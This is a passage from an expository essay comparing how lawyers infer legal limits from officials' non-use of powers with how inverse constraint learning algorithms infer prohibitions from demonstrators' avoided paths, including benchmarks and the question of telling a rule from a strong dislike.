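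The two cases differ in how hard it was to act, so Barrett was not necessarily inconsistent in joining the passage on non-use in the tariff case two years later. A legislature needs a majority to agree on a text, whereas a president can use an emergency power by signing an order. Gorsuch also suggested in the tariff case that presidents are keen on their own authority. The failure of eight presidents to sign such an order is therefore more surprising than the failure of a legislature to pass a particular law.

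Congress, like a president, may leave a power unused because using it would be politically harmful. Until 1913, state legislatures chose United States senators, so a senator who voted to give orders to state officials would have offended the people who had elected him. This could explain much of the restraint in *Printz* even if Congress never doubted that the Constitution allowed such orders. The best reply is that the restraint should then have ended once voters began electing senators, but by the court's account Congress still went decades without issuing such orders. By then, however, Congress had also learned to obtain the states' cooperation with money.

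The risk of losing in court is another reason to leave a power unused. Suppose a tariff under the emergency act is worth 10 to a president if judges uphold it and leaves him 8 worse off if they strike it down and order refunds, while a slower statute offers a certain gain of 5. A president who is 70 percent sure that the act allows the tariff can expect 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 8 = 4.6, so he will choose the slower statute, even though he thinks he probably has the emergency power. Non-use may therefore show that officials doubted they had a power, but not that they had concluded they lacked it.

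Other powers go unused for lack of opportunity, because the problems they would address are new or rarely arise. In a 2011 case about whether a state agency could sue officials of its own state in federal court, the Supreme Court admitted that such suits were almost unheard of, but it attributed this to conditions that "rarely coincide" and allowed the suit. A critic can rebut this kind of explanation by finding older problems that the same power would have helped to solve. Trade deficits, for example, were not new in 2025, since the United States had run one every year since the mid-1970s.

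But earlier presidents may not have wanted to use tariffs to address those deficits. Most of the eight favoured freer trade and spent more effort on lowering tariffs than on raising them. Their failure to impose a worldwide tariff is therefore weak evidence of a legal limit, just as a navy's failure to seize boats it did not want is weak evidence that it was forbidden to seize them. The reply has to rest on the occasions when they did want a tariff, as with the tyres and the washing machines, and used a slower procedure to impose it.

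The argument from non-use is strongest in cases like these, where officials pursued the same end by a worse means. Congress rented a jail in Georgia, and the Federal Trade Commission asked Congress for permission. A program draws the same inference when a driver takes a longer route than necessary. Litman would let judges use novelty mainly to reassure themselves that striking down one law will not bring down many others. That seems too strict for the Georgia jail but about right for the accounting board, because nobody had shown that earlier Congresses wanted to use the power they left unused.

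Another objection to giving non-use much weight is that a president who could lose a power by not using it might impose an occasional small tariff just to preserve the claim to it. Similarly, a government might withhold courtesies if each one became a duty.

### Refusing the royal assent

British constitutional lawyers face a similar problem with conventions, the unwritten rules that politicians and monarchs follow but courts do not enforce. In *The Law and the Constitution* (1933), Ivor Jennings (not the judge in *Nicaragua*) proposed identifying conventions by asking what the precedents are, whether the people involved believed that a rule bound them, and whether there is a reason for the rule. He thought that one precedent with a good reason might be enough, but that a long string of precedents without a reason would establish nothing unless it was certain that the people concerned had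 felt bound.

The usual example is the royal assent. A bill that has passed both houses of Parliament becomes law only when the monarch assents to it. The last monarch to refuse was Queen Anne, who in March 1708 rejected a bill to set up a militia in Scotland. A French fleet was on its way there with the exiled Stuart claimant to the throne, and ministers feared that the militia might side with him.

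The precedents therefore run to thousands of bills over more than three centuries. Most of them are weak evidence, because the monarch's own ministers had usually promoted the bill or at least accepted it. Monarchs could also block a measure before it passed Parliament. In 1801 George III let it be known that he would not accept Catholics in Parliament, and the prime minister, William Pitt, resigned without getting a bill through. Because no bill passed, the king's success in blocking a measure he hated does not appear in the record of royal assents.

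A better test came in 1914, when Parliament passed a bill to give Ireland its own government. Many people expected civil war in Ulster, and leading Conservatives urged George V to refuse his assent. He was deeply unhappy about the bill and considered refusing, but he assented in September. He seems to have treated refusal as a last resort rather than as forbidden, and he was afraid of dragging the crown into party politics. The most informative precedent therefore leaves Jennings's second question, whether the king believed he was bound, rather uncertain.

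The third question matters more. The reason for the rule is that an unelected monarch should not overrule an elected parliament, and this reason has become stronger as more people have gained the vote. It explains why everybody now regards a personal refusal as out of the question, though George III would not have agreed. American judges have a similar reason when they can explain why Congress would have kept a power for itself, as the majority could about taxation in the tariff case. Judges had much less to say about why a tradition of single-layer protection should bind Congress.

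The reason for the rule also helps to settle how far it extends, which the precedents cannot do alone. In 2019 the House of Commons twice passed bills about leaving the European Union against the government's wishes, and the Queen assented to both. Some lawyers had argued that ministers could properly advise her to refuse, and others replied that this would defeat the purpose of the rule. Three centuries of assent were little help, because governments had so rarely opposed a bill that both houses had passed, and the refusal of 1708 was on ministers' advice. If the purpose is to protect Parliament's decisions, it should not matter much whether the monarch or the prime minister wants to override them.

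The convention, whatever its scope, has not removed the legal power. A bill still needs royal assent to become law, and a monarch who refused it would be breaking a political rule while exercising a legal right. Frankfurter's remark that authority does not evaporate through disuse applies to the crown as well as to the Federal Trade Commission. Long non-use may be good evidence that people accept a rule against using a power, without being evidence that the power never existed.

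## How an algorithm infers a prohibition from what demonstrators avoid

Judges have to argue about how much officials wanted a power they did not use, but robotics researchers usually begin by specifying what a demonstrator wants, as a reward or a cost. Their programs can then calculate which better options the demonstrator passed up.

### Cheaper paths that the expert did not take

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, assume that an expert completes each task as efficiently as the constraints allow, for example by taking the shortest permitted path. If a program finds a more efficient path that the expert was physically able to follow, something on that path must be off limits, because otherwise the expert would have taken it.

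To find such paths, the program needs the task's start and end points, a model of how the vehicle moves, and the limits of its controls. It begins with one feasible path that scores better than the demonstration on the task's objective. It then repeatedly changes the path by a random amount in a random direction, keeping only changes that leave it feasible and still better than the demonstration. This produces many paths that the expert could have taken but did not.

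The program next divides the space into cells and searches for a set of forbidden cells. No demonstration may pass through a forbidden cell, and every path that scores better than the demonstrated one must pass through at least one.

A long path that scores better than the demonstration is weak evidence, since any of its cells could be the forbidden one. Chou and colleagues therefore also generate paths that differ from the demonstration at only one point. If such a path scores better, the cell at that point must be forbidden, because the expert went through all the others. Similarly, a driver who follows the usual road but swings wide around one lay-by tells us more about what was wrong with the usual route than a driver who takes an entirely different road.

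One example of the method uses a five-by-five grid with a U-shaped forbidden area. Each of the 25 cells could be allowed or forbidden, so there are about 33.6 million possible sets of forbidden cells. Four demonstrations reduce these to 256 if the program uses only the fact that the cells the expert crossed are allowed. If it also uses the more efficient paths that the expert avoided, three possibilities remain. These differ only in two cells, and every more efficient path that crosses one of them also crosses the other. The program can therefore determine that at least one of the two is forbidden but not which, and more demonstrations of the same kind would not help.

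In such cases the program can be cautious and report a cell as forbidden only if every set that fits the demonstrations includes it. It checks this by assuming that the cell is allowed and looking for a set that still fits. If there isn't one, the cell must be forbidden.

Chou and colleagues also prove that, however many demonstrations a program sees, it can guarantee that a place is forbidden only if that place lies within the distance the agent can travel in one step from the edge of the forbidden region. A shortcut through the middle has to cross the edge first, so a ban on the edge alone would explain why the expert doesn't take it. Similarly, if people always walk around a field, we have reason to think they may not cross its boundary, but their detours don't show whether being in the middle is also forbidden.

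The basic method also treats every lower-cost path as equally certain to be forbidden, whether it would have saved one metre or a kilometre, but people are not that exact. When Chou and colleagues used recordings of people steering a simulated car between trees and around a box, they allowed for some clumsiness. If a person's path cost c, the program treated any path costing less than 0.9c as certainly forbidden. The probability that a path was forbidden then fell steadily from one to zero as its cost rose from 0.9c to c. The errors were larger than in their other experiments, as they had expected.

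### How much a prohibition explains

Scobee and Sastry put probabilities at the centre of the method. They assume that an agent usually prefers paths with higher rewards but doesn't always choose the best one. If R is the total reward of a path, the probability that the agent takes it is

P(path) = e^R / Z

Here e is about 2.718, and Z is the sum of e^R over every path open to the agent, so the probabilities add up to one. Raising a path's reward by one makes it about 2.7 times as likely relative to the others.

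A constraint C removes some paths, so the sum shrinks from Z to Z(C) and each remaining path becomes more probable. For N independent demonstrations with rewards R1 to RN, none of which breaks the constraint, the probability of seeing them all is

e^(R1 + … + RN) / Z(C)^N

The numerator is the same for every constraint, so the best explanation is the constraint that makes Z(C) smallest. This is the prohibition that rules out the paths the agent would most probably have taken without it. The program cannot choose a prohibition that rules out a demonstrated path, because the agent could not have taken a path that was closed to it.

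Suppose visitors can reach a library from the gate by four routes. Crossing the courtyard has a reward of −2, walking round the building to the left or right has a reward of −4, and climbing over the roof has a reward of −8. We watch ten visitors, of whom five go left, five go right, and none use the courtyard or the roof.

If nothing is forbidden, the model predicts that 78.5 percent of visitors will cross the courtyard, 10.6 percent will go around it in each direction and 0.2 percent will climb over the roof. The chance that ten visitors would all avoid the courtyard is then about 1 in 4.8 million, so a ban on the courtyard makes the observations about 4.8 million times more likely. With the courtyard closed, the model predicts that 0.9 percent of visitors will choose the roof, so a further ban on the roof multiplies the likelihood by only about 1.1.

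The visitors avoided both routes ten times out of ten, so a simple count of abstentions would treat the two alike. The program distinguishes them by how much reward the visitors gave up by avoiding each one. It again uses the likelihood ratio (1 − v)^n / (1 − p)^n, with v at zero and p at 0.785 for the courtyard and 0.009 for the roof. Here the program can calculate p from the reward, whereas nobody could look up its value for a nuclear crisis. The method of Chou and colleagues would also infer that something in the courtyard is forbidden, because that route had a higher reward than the ones people took, but it would conclude nothing about the roof.

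Scobee and Sastry's program adds prohibitions one at a time, choosing the one that removes the most remaining probability. This may miss the best combination, but they prove that the resulting set removes at least 63 percent as much probability as the best set of the same size. The program stops when another prohibition would improve the fit by less than a chosen threshold.

Scobee and Sastry measure fit with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions differ from the mix of paths in the demonstrations. In the library example, banning the courtyard reduces the divergence by 1.54, and banning the roof as well reduces it by only 0.009. With their threshold of 0.1, the program would stop after banning the courtyard.

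This measure ignores the number of demonstrations. If a thousand visitors had divided evenly between left and right, the likelihood ratio would favour a ban on the roof by about 9,000 to one, but the improvement in fit would still be 0.009 and the program would still leave the roof off its list. This is sensible because a small mistake about the reward could produce the same record, and a longer record would strengthen the apparent evidence for a ban without correcting the mistake. If the climb was more tiring than the researchers assumed and its reward should have been −12 instead of −8, only about one visitor in 6,000 would choose it with the courtyard closed, so a ban would not be needed to explain why nobody did.

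### An unattractive move and an obstacle on the floor

Scobee and Sastry first tried the method on simulated agents that crossed a nine-by-nine grid from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right. The agents preferred short paths and could move diagonally. The constraints excluded some cells, some moves and one kind of ground. From 100 demonstrations, the program correctly identified constraints of all three types, but it failed to detect a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. An agent heading right would almost never make that move even if it were allowed, so the model predicted that 100 demonstrations would probably not include it.

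The ban the program missed is like Hart's laws against things that most people would never think of doing. The program was right not to infer it from those runs. It lists only the prohibitions that changed the agents' behaviour, so it would be a mistake to read the list as a complete set of rules.

The choice of threshold involves a compromise. At lower thresholds, the program reported more constraints that did not exist, though more demonstrations reduced these errors. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the program could match the recorded paths very closely even when many of the prohibitions it inferred were false. A close fit to a few demonstrations is therefore poor evidence that the program has found the right rules.

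In the second test, 16 volunteers walked across a room with an obstacle on the floor. The program divided the floor into squares one foot wide and had to infer the obstacle's location from the volunteers' paths. It found the obstacle in the middle of the room. It marked only some of the squares the obstacle covered, but enough to make the rest unlikely to be visited. It also marked three empty squares. A lower threshold might have filled in the rest of the obstacle, at the risk of marking more empty squares.

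Scobee and Sastry recorded people walking across the empty floor and estimated the reward from those paths, so they were comparing behaviour with and without the obstacle. These recordings are a much better source for p than an engineer's intuition. Lawyers seldom have such a baseline, because the years before a rule usually differ from the years after it in many other ways. France spared English fishermen in 1779 but not in the late seventeenth century, and the wars, the navies and the king's hopes of reciprocity had changed too.

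### Why an unrestricted search forbids everything unseen

If a program may forbid any combination of states and actions, the most likely set of constraints is always the one that forbids everything the demonstrators did not do. Each extra prohibition removes some probability from paths that nobody took, which makes the observed paths a little more likely without ruling out any demonstration. In the library example, the program would forbid the roof as well as the courtyard, along with any other unused route.

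If we choose rules only by how probable they make a record of behavior, we will always get the strictest rules the record allows. The version of Oren and Meneguzzi's program that lists as prohibited whatever nobody has ever done has this flaw, and a lawyer who treated every case of non-practice as a custom would make the same mistake.

To keep the program from forbidding more than it needs to, researchers can restrict it to a library of plausible constraints or penalize each prohibition it adds. Scobee and Sastry's search, which adds prohibitions one at a time and uses a threshold to decide when to stop, has a similar effect. An illustration in the survey by Liu and colleagues shows a demonstrator detouring around the central row of a grid. Forbidding the top and bottom rows as well would also fit the path, but only a ban on the central row explains the extra steps, so a program that looks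 for the smallest sufficient set of prohibitions would choose that ban alone.

Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to settings with too many states to list, such as the possible joint angles of a robot. They train a neural network to score each combination of state and action from zero (forbidden) to one (allowed). A simulated agent pursues the known reward under the current scores. Training then raises the scores of what the experts did and lowers the scores of what the agent did. These two steps repeat until the agent behaves like the experts. A separate term in the calculation pushes all the scores towards one, so the network forbids as little as possible.

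Their illustration has two bridges, with a lion on the shorter one. The expert knows about the lion and takes the longer bridge. The agent trains in a simulator without the lion, so it heads for the shorter bridge until it learns from the expert's detour to avoid it. It doesn't learn why the expert took the detour, and a police order closing the bridge would have had the same effect on the scores. That may not matter to an engineer, but an observer who wants to know whether there is a rule still has to exclude the lion as the explanation.

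Some researchers deliberately forbid everything unseen. Liu and colleagues describe a method by Lindner and others (2024) that treats a way of behaving as safe only if it is a blend of ways that experts have demonstrated. The program then needs no information about what the experts wanted, which is useful when nobody knows the reward. However, a robot trained this way may perform badly on a new task, because it can only recombine what it has seen. The policy is reasonable for a machine that could hurt somebody, but it doesn't show that everything the machine avoids is forbidden.

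### Careless and disobedient demonstrators

The ratio of 4.8 million to one depends on the assumptions that we know the reward and that the visitors pursue it fairly carefully, know about all four routes and never break a rule. Any of these assumptions can be wrong, and the ratio can then change enormously.

Suppose the visitors are wandering and the rewards matter to them only a tenth as much. The courtyard would then attract only 31 percent of them if it were open, and their avoidance of it would favour a ban by about 43 to one. With the courtyard closed, their avoidance of the roof would favour a ban there by about 18 to one, because people who pay little attention to effort should sometimes climb the stairs. Both bans would now pass the threshold of 0.1, so the program would report both. The visitors' behaviour is the same as before, and the result changes only because the researchers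 assume the visitors are less purposeful.

Experts may also choose a good path that is not the best one. *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2020) requires only that a demonstration be close to a local optimum, meaning a path that no small change would improve. A driver who has settled on a decent route to work and adjusts it slightly for traffic would qualify, even if a much better route exists across town. The method can also estimate parts of the cost that the researchers do not know, and it classifies a place as unsafe only if every constraint that fits the demonstrations makes it unsafe. Other programs infer the whole reward together with the constraint, which is harder because many combinations fit the same behaviour.

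Disobedience is a harder problem for Scobee and Sastry's method, which cannot learn a constraint that even one demonstration breaks. The first version of Oren and Meneguzzi's program had the same weakness, as when a single traveller changed planes in London. If one of the ten library visitors had crossed the courtyard, a program with this weakness could not have inferred a ban, even though the record would still be strong evidence of one. If people break such rules one time in ten, nine detours and one crossing favour a ban by about 51,000 to one.

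Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested how methods based on neural networks handle demonstrators who sometimes break the rule. These networks give scores instead of a flat yes or no, so one breach does not rule out a constraint. For a simulated running robot that was not supposed to go too far backwards, the researchers produced sets of demonstrations in which 20, 50 or 80 percent of the runs contained a breach. Agents trained on the results broke the rule more often as that share rose. The maximum likelihood method of Anwar and colleagues held up best, but it also did much worse at 80 percent. With that many breaches, an observer who had not been told the rule might reasonably doubt that there was one.

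### Demonstrators who cannot see the whole scene

If the visitors have never heard of the courtyard, their detours are no evidence that it is closed. Partial ignorance weakens the evidence by an amount that depends on whether the visitors share that ignorance. If each visitor has a one-in-five chance of not knowing about the courtyard, independently of the others, ten detours favour a ban by about 20,000 to one. This is far below 4.8 million to one but still strong evidence.

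Suppose that all ten relied on the same printed map, which has a one-in-five chance of leaving the courtyard out. The ratio drops to five to one. Another thousand visitors with the same map would hardly raise it, because the missing courtyard would explain all their detours at once. Abstention by governments that learn their options from the same handbook, or from each other, calls for similar caution.

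People also discover their surroundings as they go. A first-aid worker in an unfamiliar house may head for the nearest door, find the passage blocked and turn back. Their path is far from the shortest, and a program that assumed the worker already knew the layout would infer obstacles that were never there. Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Inferring Obstacles and Path Validity from Visibility-Constrained Demonstrations*, model a demonstrator who sees in every direction but not through walls. The demonstrator repeatedly plans the shortest path around the obstacles seen so far and follows it a little way before planning again.

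Their program then takes a proposed path and tries to draw a floor plan in which that path is clear. The floor plan must also explain every turn the demonstrator took, given what the demonstrator could see at the time. If the program finds such a floor plan, the path is possibly safe. If it proves that none exists, the path is certainly unsafe. Sometimes it runs out of time before it can do either.

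Knuth and colleagues tested this on a simulated house with 100 candidate paths, repeating the test 50 times. On average, the program classified 64 paths as certainly unsafe and 14 as possibly safe, and left the other 22 undecided. Only about five of the 14 were actually safe, so the program is far more useful for excluding paths than for approving them. "Possibly safe" means only that the demonstration does not rule the path out, and a robot that can back away from a wall loses little by trying it.

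The program must be given the points from which the demonstrator looked around, much as Wood needed to know what a silent state had heard about. Nobody has a comparable record of what a foreign ministry noticed over fifty years. The program also assumes that walls consist of straight segments and that each one touches the demonstrator's path at a corner where the demonstrator turned, so it cannot infer a freestanding obstacle in the middle of a room. These requirements are strict even for a two-dimensional house.

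### Bad luck and degrees of belief

The formula for the probability of a path is exact only when every action has a predictable result. On an icy path beside a pond, a walker may keep to the side away from the water, even though the whole path is open, because she might slip. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes how McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021) dealt with this. They define certain states as forbidden and allow an action if its chance of leading to one is low enough. The program has to estimate both the forbidden states and how much risk the demonstrators were prepared to accept. Their model also lets each choice depend only on what the agent could know at the time.

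In a related approach that doesn't assume an absolute ban, Gaurav and colleagues (2023) infer a cost that the demonstrators keep below some limit on average, so an occasional run above the limit need not count as a breach. This suits a driver who tries to keep a safe distance but sometimes can't because another car cuts in, but it is very poorly suited to an absolute rule such as the one against torture.

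Bayesian methods address a different weakness: Scobee and Sastry's program lists constraints without indicating how certain they are. A route may be missing from the list because people used it or because nobody had much reason to. Papadimitriou and colleagues, whose work Liu and colleagues also describe, instead calculate a probability for each possible set of constraints. In the library example, a program that started with a 50 percent probability for each ban would end with a probability near 100 percent that the courtyard was closed and about 52 percent that the roof was. The 52 percent figure reflects the evidence better than either listing the roof or leaving it out, because the ten visits provided almost no information about the roof.

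The original Bayesian method works only where the states can be listed one by one. Liu, Luo and colleagues extended it to continuous settings with a neural network that gives a range of plausible scores for each state and action instead of a single score. Subramanian and colleagues (2024) let the user choose a confidence level and aim to return a constraint that is, with that confidence, at least as strict as the true one. An engineer can also use their method to decide when to stop collecting demonstrations.

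### How well the programs do

Testing any of these methods requires knowing the true constraints, and nobody knows exactly which ones human drivers obey. Liu and colleagues therefore chose the constraints for their benchmark themselves. They trained expert agents with those constraints, recorded the agents' behavior, and gave only the recordings to the programs being tested. They then trained new agents with the constraints each program inferred and counted how often those agents broke the real ones.

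Five of the tasks involve simulated robots that must not pass a certain point. The other two use traffic recorded on German motorways, where a car controlled by the program must stay below 40 metres per second (144 km/h) or keep at least 20 metres from other vehicles. The table gives the percentage of 100 test runs in which the new agent broke the constraint. The classifier learns to tell the experts' behaviour from the agent's, and the penalty method subtracts from the reward whenever the agent acts unlike the experts. Liu and colleagues proposed the Bayesian method.

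| Task | Classifier | Penalty | Maximum likelihood | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah robot | 47 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Ant robot | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Pendulum | 58 | 100 | 73 | 39 |
| Walking robot | 0 | 0 | 19 | 7 |
| Swimming robot | 84 | 42 | 88 | 59 |
| Motorway, speed | 33 | 14 | 31 | 24 |
| Motorway, distance | 33 | 19 | 41 | 31 |

No method does best throughout. The penalty method has the fewest breaches on the motorway, but its agent drives so badly that its average reward in the speed task is −19.3, compared with −0.9 for the Bayesian method. An agent can avoid breaking rules by doing very little, so the researchers report both breaches and reward. In the pendulum task, the forbidden side gives more reward, and even the Bayesian method produces an agent that breaks the constraint in 39 runs out of 100.

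The test conditions were also fairly favourable. Liu and colleagues chose constraints that an agent unaware of them tends to break to earn more reward, and left out prohibitions on things the agent would have no reason to do anyway. The motorway traffic is real, but the demonstrations came from an artificial agent that obeyed limits the researchers had added, so the results do not measure how well a program would recover the rules that human drivers follow.

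Small random disturbances to the robots' movements did no harm and sometimes helped. With them, two of the methods inferred stricter constraints, and their agents broke the real constraints less often. Larger disturbances made the results worse.

### The methods in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still use the 2018 inference. *DEMONSTRATE* (2025) describes a system that controls robots from task descriptions in ordinary language. The system simulates random control inputs, keeps those that would have had a lower cost-function value than the demonstration, and treats them as breaches of an unknown constraint. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) still assumes that the reward is known. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) still relies on capable demonstrators,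 as the word "Optimality" in its title indicates.

Researchers have made more progress in choosing what to observe. Asking one person to get from the east attic to the west attic might show whether the roof is closed, while watching a hundred more people walk from the gate to the library will not. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) automates this choice with a program that picks the start and goal expected to reduce uncertainty about the constraints most, requests a demonstration, and repeats. The tests used simulated vehicles, including a quadcopter, and a real robot arm. An observer of governments cannot set them tasks, but can look for past occasions when the forbidden act would have been the obvious choice.

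The constraints have also become more varied. A rule may concern the order of events, such as washing one's hands before touching food, without forbidding any single state or action. *ILCL* (2025) infers such rules from demonstrations, and its tests include applying them in new, randomly generated environments. *Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning* (2026) learns constraints from visual recordings of a task.

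Most tests still take place in simulators. In their survey, Liu and colleagues note that researchers have not extensively studied whether learned constraints carry over to real-world control. They also note that most methods infer fixed constraints, although a safe distance between cars depends on speed, traffic and weather. A program that learned a single distance from recordings made in different conditions might leave too much space at low speed on a dry road and dangerously little at high speed on a wet one.

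A program may reproduce an expert's caution perfectly and still misidentify the rule behind it. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) considers a vehicle that must not hit a tree. The expert avoids the tree and also every combination of position and speed that would make a collision unavoidable. Because the recordings contain none of these situations, the program treats them all as forbidden. It therefore infers a region larger than the tree, whose size depends on how well the expert's vehicle steers and brakes. A more nimble vehicle could pass safely through part of that region.

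## Whether behaviour can separate a rule from a strong dislike

It is easier to infer what someone avoids than why they avoid it. The programs described so far infer a constraint when a demonstrator gives up reward to avoid something, but a demonstrator who strongly dislikes the thing would do the same. For one agent doing one task, the two explanations can predict the same behaviour.

### A ban and a large enough penalty

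Suppose a short cut would save a driver five minutes. If the law closes it, an obedient driver takes the longer road. So does a driver who dislikes the short cut enough to drive six extra minutes, or six hundred, to avoid it. Let G be the reward of the best route that breaks the supposed rule minus the reward of the best route that keeps it. Any penalty larger than G leads to the same choice as a ban.

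Allowing for imperfect choices hardly helps to separate a ban from a strong dislike. In the library example, ten visitors avoided a courtyard even though crossing it would have saved them effort, which was about 4.8 million times more likely under a ban than under no restriction. But if the visitors are free to cross and dislike the courtyard by 10 units of reward, the model predicts that only about one in 6,000 will cross it. Ten detours are then less than 1.002 times as likely under a ban as under the dislike.

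The standard way of training an agent to obey a constraint also relies on a penalty. Liu and colleagues explain in their survey that the program assigns each forbidden act a penalty, multiplies it by a weight λ (lambda), and subtracts the result from the reward. It adjusts λ until the agent stays within the constraint. An agent trained this way to obey a rule maximises reward minus a weighted penalty, which also describes an agent with a dislike.

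### Wants, mistakes and the simplest explanation

Researchers who infer rewards from behaviour had a similar problem before anyone tried to infer constraints. A reward of zero for every outcome is consistent with any behaviour, because no other behaviour would have earned more. Doubling all the rewards also leaves the agent's choices unchanged. Watching the agent in many settings can rule out some of the possible rewards, but only if the agent pursues its goals reasonably well.

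*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It describes a person as a reward, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. Even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, any reward fits, because one can always define a planner that turns it into the observed behaviour. A visitor who never crosses the courtyard may dislike crossing it and plan sensibly, or may long to cross it but be too frightened.

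Choosing the simplest explanation is not a reliable way to find the right one, because Armstrong and Mindermann show that some absurd explanations are close to the simplest possible. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the planner and the reward. One absurd explanation is that the person wants nothing and has a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward. Another is that the person wants only to do exactly what he does at each moment.

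They also show that reversing both the wants and the planner in any sensible explanation gives another that is about as simple and fits equally well. The visitor might hate the courtyard and be good at getting what he wants, or love it and reliably do the opposite of what he wants, and simplicity alone cannot rule out the second description.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation most people would accept is more complicated than the absurd ones. This argument is weaker, and they call their support for it mostly qualitative. They point out that a full account of human bias would have to include details such as why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The sensible explanation is therefore long, but so is a complete description of somebody's behaviour, and the shortest way to write that description might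 be to describe the person's real wants and biases. The argument about reversing both parts does not depend on whether the sensible explanation is more complicated.

People still judge what others want all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what behaviour is roughly rational, and that they could not have learned these assumptions from observation alone. Lawyers make such assumptions when they suppose that a navy wants trained gunners or that a president wants power. Whether a rule exists is a further unknown, so telling a rule from a dislike requires another assumption or a different kind of evidence.

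### Inferring a penalty instead of a constraint

If a penalty produces the same behaviour as a ban, an engineer may not need to infer a ban. In *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth asked whether ordinary reward inference could replace constraint inference.

Programs like that of Anwar and colleagues have to readjust λ as they revise the constraint. Hugessen and colleagues prove that this is unnecessary if the program may also choose any positive multiple of each cost it considers. Suppose a penalty of 6 is needed to keep an agent out of the courtyard. One program might learn a cost of 1 and a weight λ of 6, while a simpler one learns a cost of 6 directly. The simpler program could not do this if it had to score each act between zero and one.

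If rewards and costs are both weighted sums of the same features, a solution to a suitable reward inference problem provably also solves the constraint inference problem. The known reward stays fixed, and the program infers only the cost to subtract from it.

Hugessen and colleagues tested this on the five simulated robots from the benchmark described earlier, training each version five times from different random starting points. Averaged over the robots, even their basic version broke the constraints less often than Anwar and colleagues' method. It also usually earned more reward, though the difference was not always statistically significant.

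They then made three changes. They discouraged the program from penalising anything the expert had done, estimated future rewards and future penalties separately, and periodically reset part of the network to limit the influence of early training. This version earned significantly more reward than the older method on all four summary measures, and broke the constraints significantly less often on three of four. Most of the improvement over the basic version came from the first change.

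Results for individual robots were less consistent. On three of the five, at least one version clearly earned more reward than the older method with a similar rate of violations, and on the other two the ranges overlapped. For the half-cheetah robot, both the improved version and the older method produced agents that almost never violated the constraint, whether 20, 50 or 80 percent of the demonstrations contained a violation. The improved version's advantage in reward was statistically significant only at 20 percent.

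Hugessen and colleagues do not conclude that reward inference is always better. They used a different learning algorithm from the earlier work, which may account for some of the difference, and they had considerable difficulty making the older method work with it. But the experts in these tests obeyed real limits, and a program that could learn only penalties reproduced their behaviour at least as well as one that modelled the limits explicitly. An engineer who wants only to copy the expert on the same task may not need to distinguish a rule from a dislike.

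### Other bodies and other goals

The distinction matters more when somebody wants to apply what the program learned to a new situation. Cars and lorries must both stop at red lights, so it would be useful for the program to learn that rule by watching cars and then apply it to a lorry.

Anwar and colleagues ran a similar test with simulated robots. Their program was given the behaviour of an ant-like robot that stayed out of an area behind its starting point, although moving backwards was easier. They compared their method with one that added the inferred constraint directly to the reward. On the original robot, the two methods did equally well.

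They then transferred the constraints each method had learned to an ant with two of its legs disabled, and to a much simpler robot rewarded for moving in a circle. Because the simpler robot had no legs, the constraints for that test were learned from the ant's position alone. Only the agents using their method's constraints performed as well as an expert. Those using the other method's constraints never entered the forbidden area, but they got even less reward than agents given no constraints, apparently because the constraints ruled out far too much.

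This shows that methods that agree on one task may have learned different things. It is weaker evidence against penalties, because the rival method's penalty became infinite for anything it classified as completely forbidden, which made it a ban too. The method failed because this ban was too broad, not because the agents found it worthwhile to accept a penalty.

*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested penalties more directly, partly in reply to Hugessen and colleagues. In one example, an expert can take a shorter route with a reward of 2, which passes through an unsafe place, or a longer route with a reward of 1. The expert takes the longer route. A program can explain this choice by inferring a penalty of 1.5 for the unsafe place, which makes the shorter route worth only 0.5.

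Suppose that in a new setting the shorter route is worth 2.5 and the longer one 0.5. The old penalty lowers the shorter route's value to 1, which is still higher than 0.5, so the agent goes through the unsafe place. An agent that had learned a ban would still take the longer route.

Yue and colleagues found the same failure in four small grids. They increased the reward for reaching the goal from 1 to 2, 7, 7 and 15 respectively, and made the agents' movements less predictable. Agents with learned penalties entered forbidden squares in the new settings, while agents with learned bans came to avoid them. Learning penalties had taken less training, and Yue and colleagues prove that it generally needs fewer samples. They conclude that the extra samples needed to learn bans are worth collecting if the agent will work in a new setting.

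But the researchers had told the program that learned the bans to look for hard constraints, so it did not discover from the demonstrations that they were bans. If the expert in the example had had only a dislike of the unsafe place, with a penalty of 1.5, she would have taken the shorter route in the new setting, and the program with the penalty would have predicted this correctly. The experiment shows what can go wrong if one mistakes a rule for a dislike, but not how to tell them apart in the original demonstrations.

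Hugessen and colleagues had suggested avoiding this failure by learning a penalty, then treating it as a constraint in a new task and adjusting its weight until the agent obeys. That would keep the agent out of the unsafe place in Yue's example, but somebody has to decide that the penalty is a constraint. Where a mistake could injure someone, it is sensible to assume that it is, because a robot that obeys a nonexistent rule usually wastes only some time. A court cannot make the same assumption, because mistaking a government's distaste for a duty would wrongly restrict what that government may do.

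### More tasks and more people

Observing someone do several tasks may distinguish a rule from a strong dislike even if observing one task cannot. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) give the example of a friend in your kitchen. Whether you ask her to make toast or wash the dishes, you expect her not to break the plates. Their program is given the rewards for several tasks and demonstrations of experts doing them, and it searches for one constraint that fits them all.

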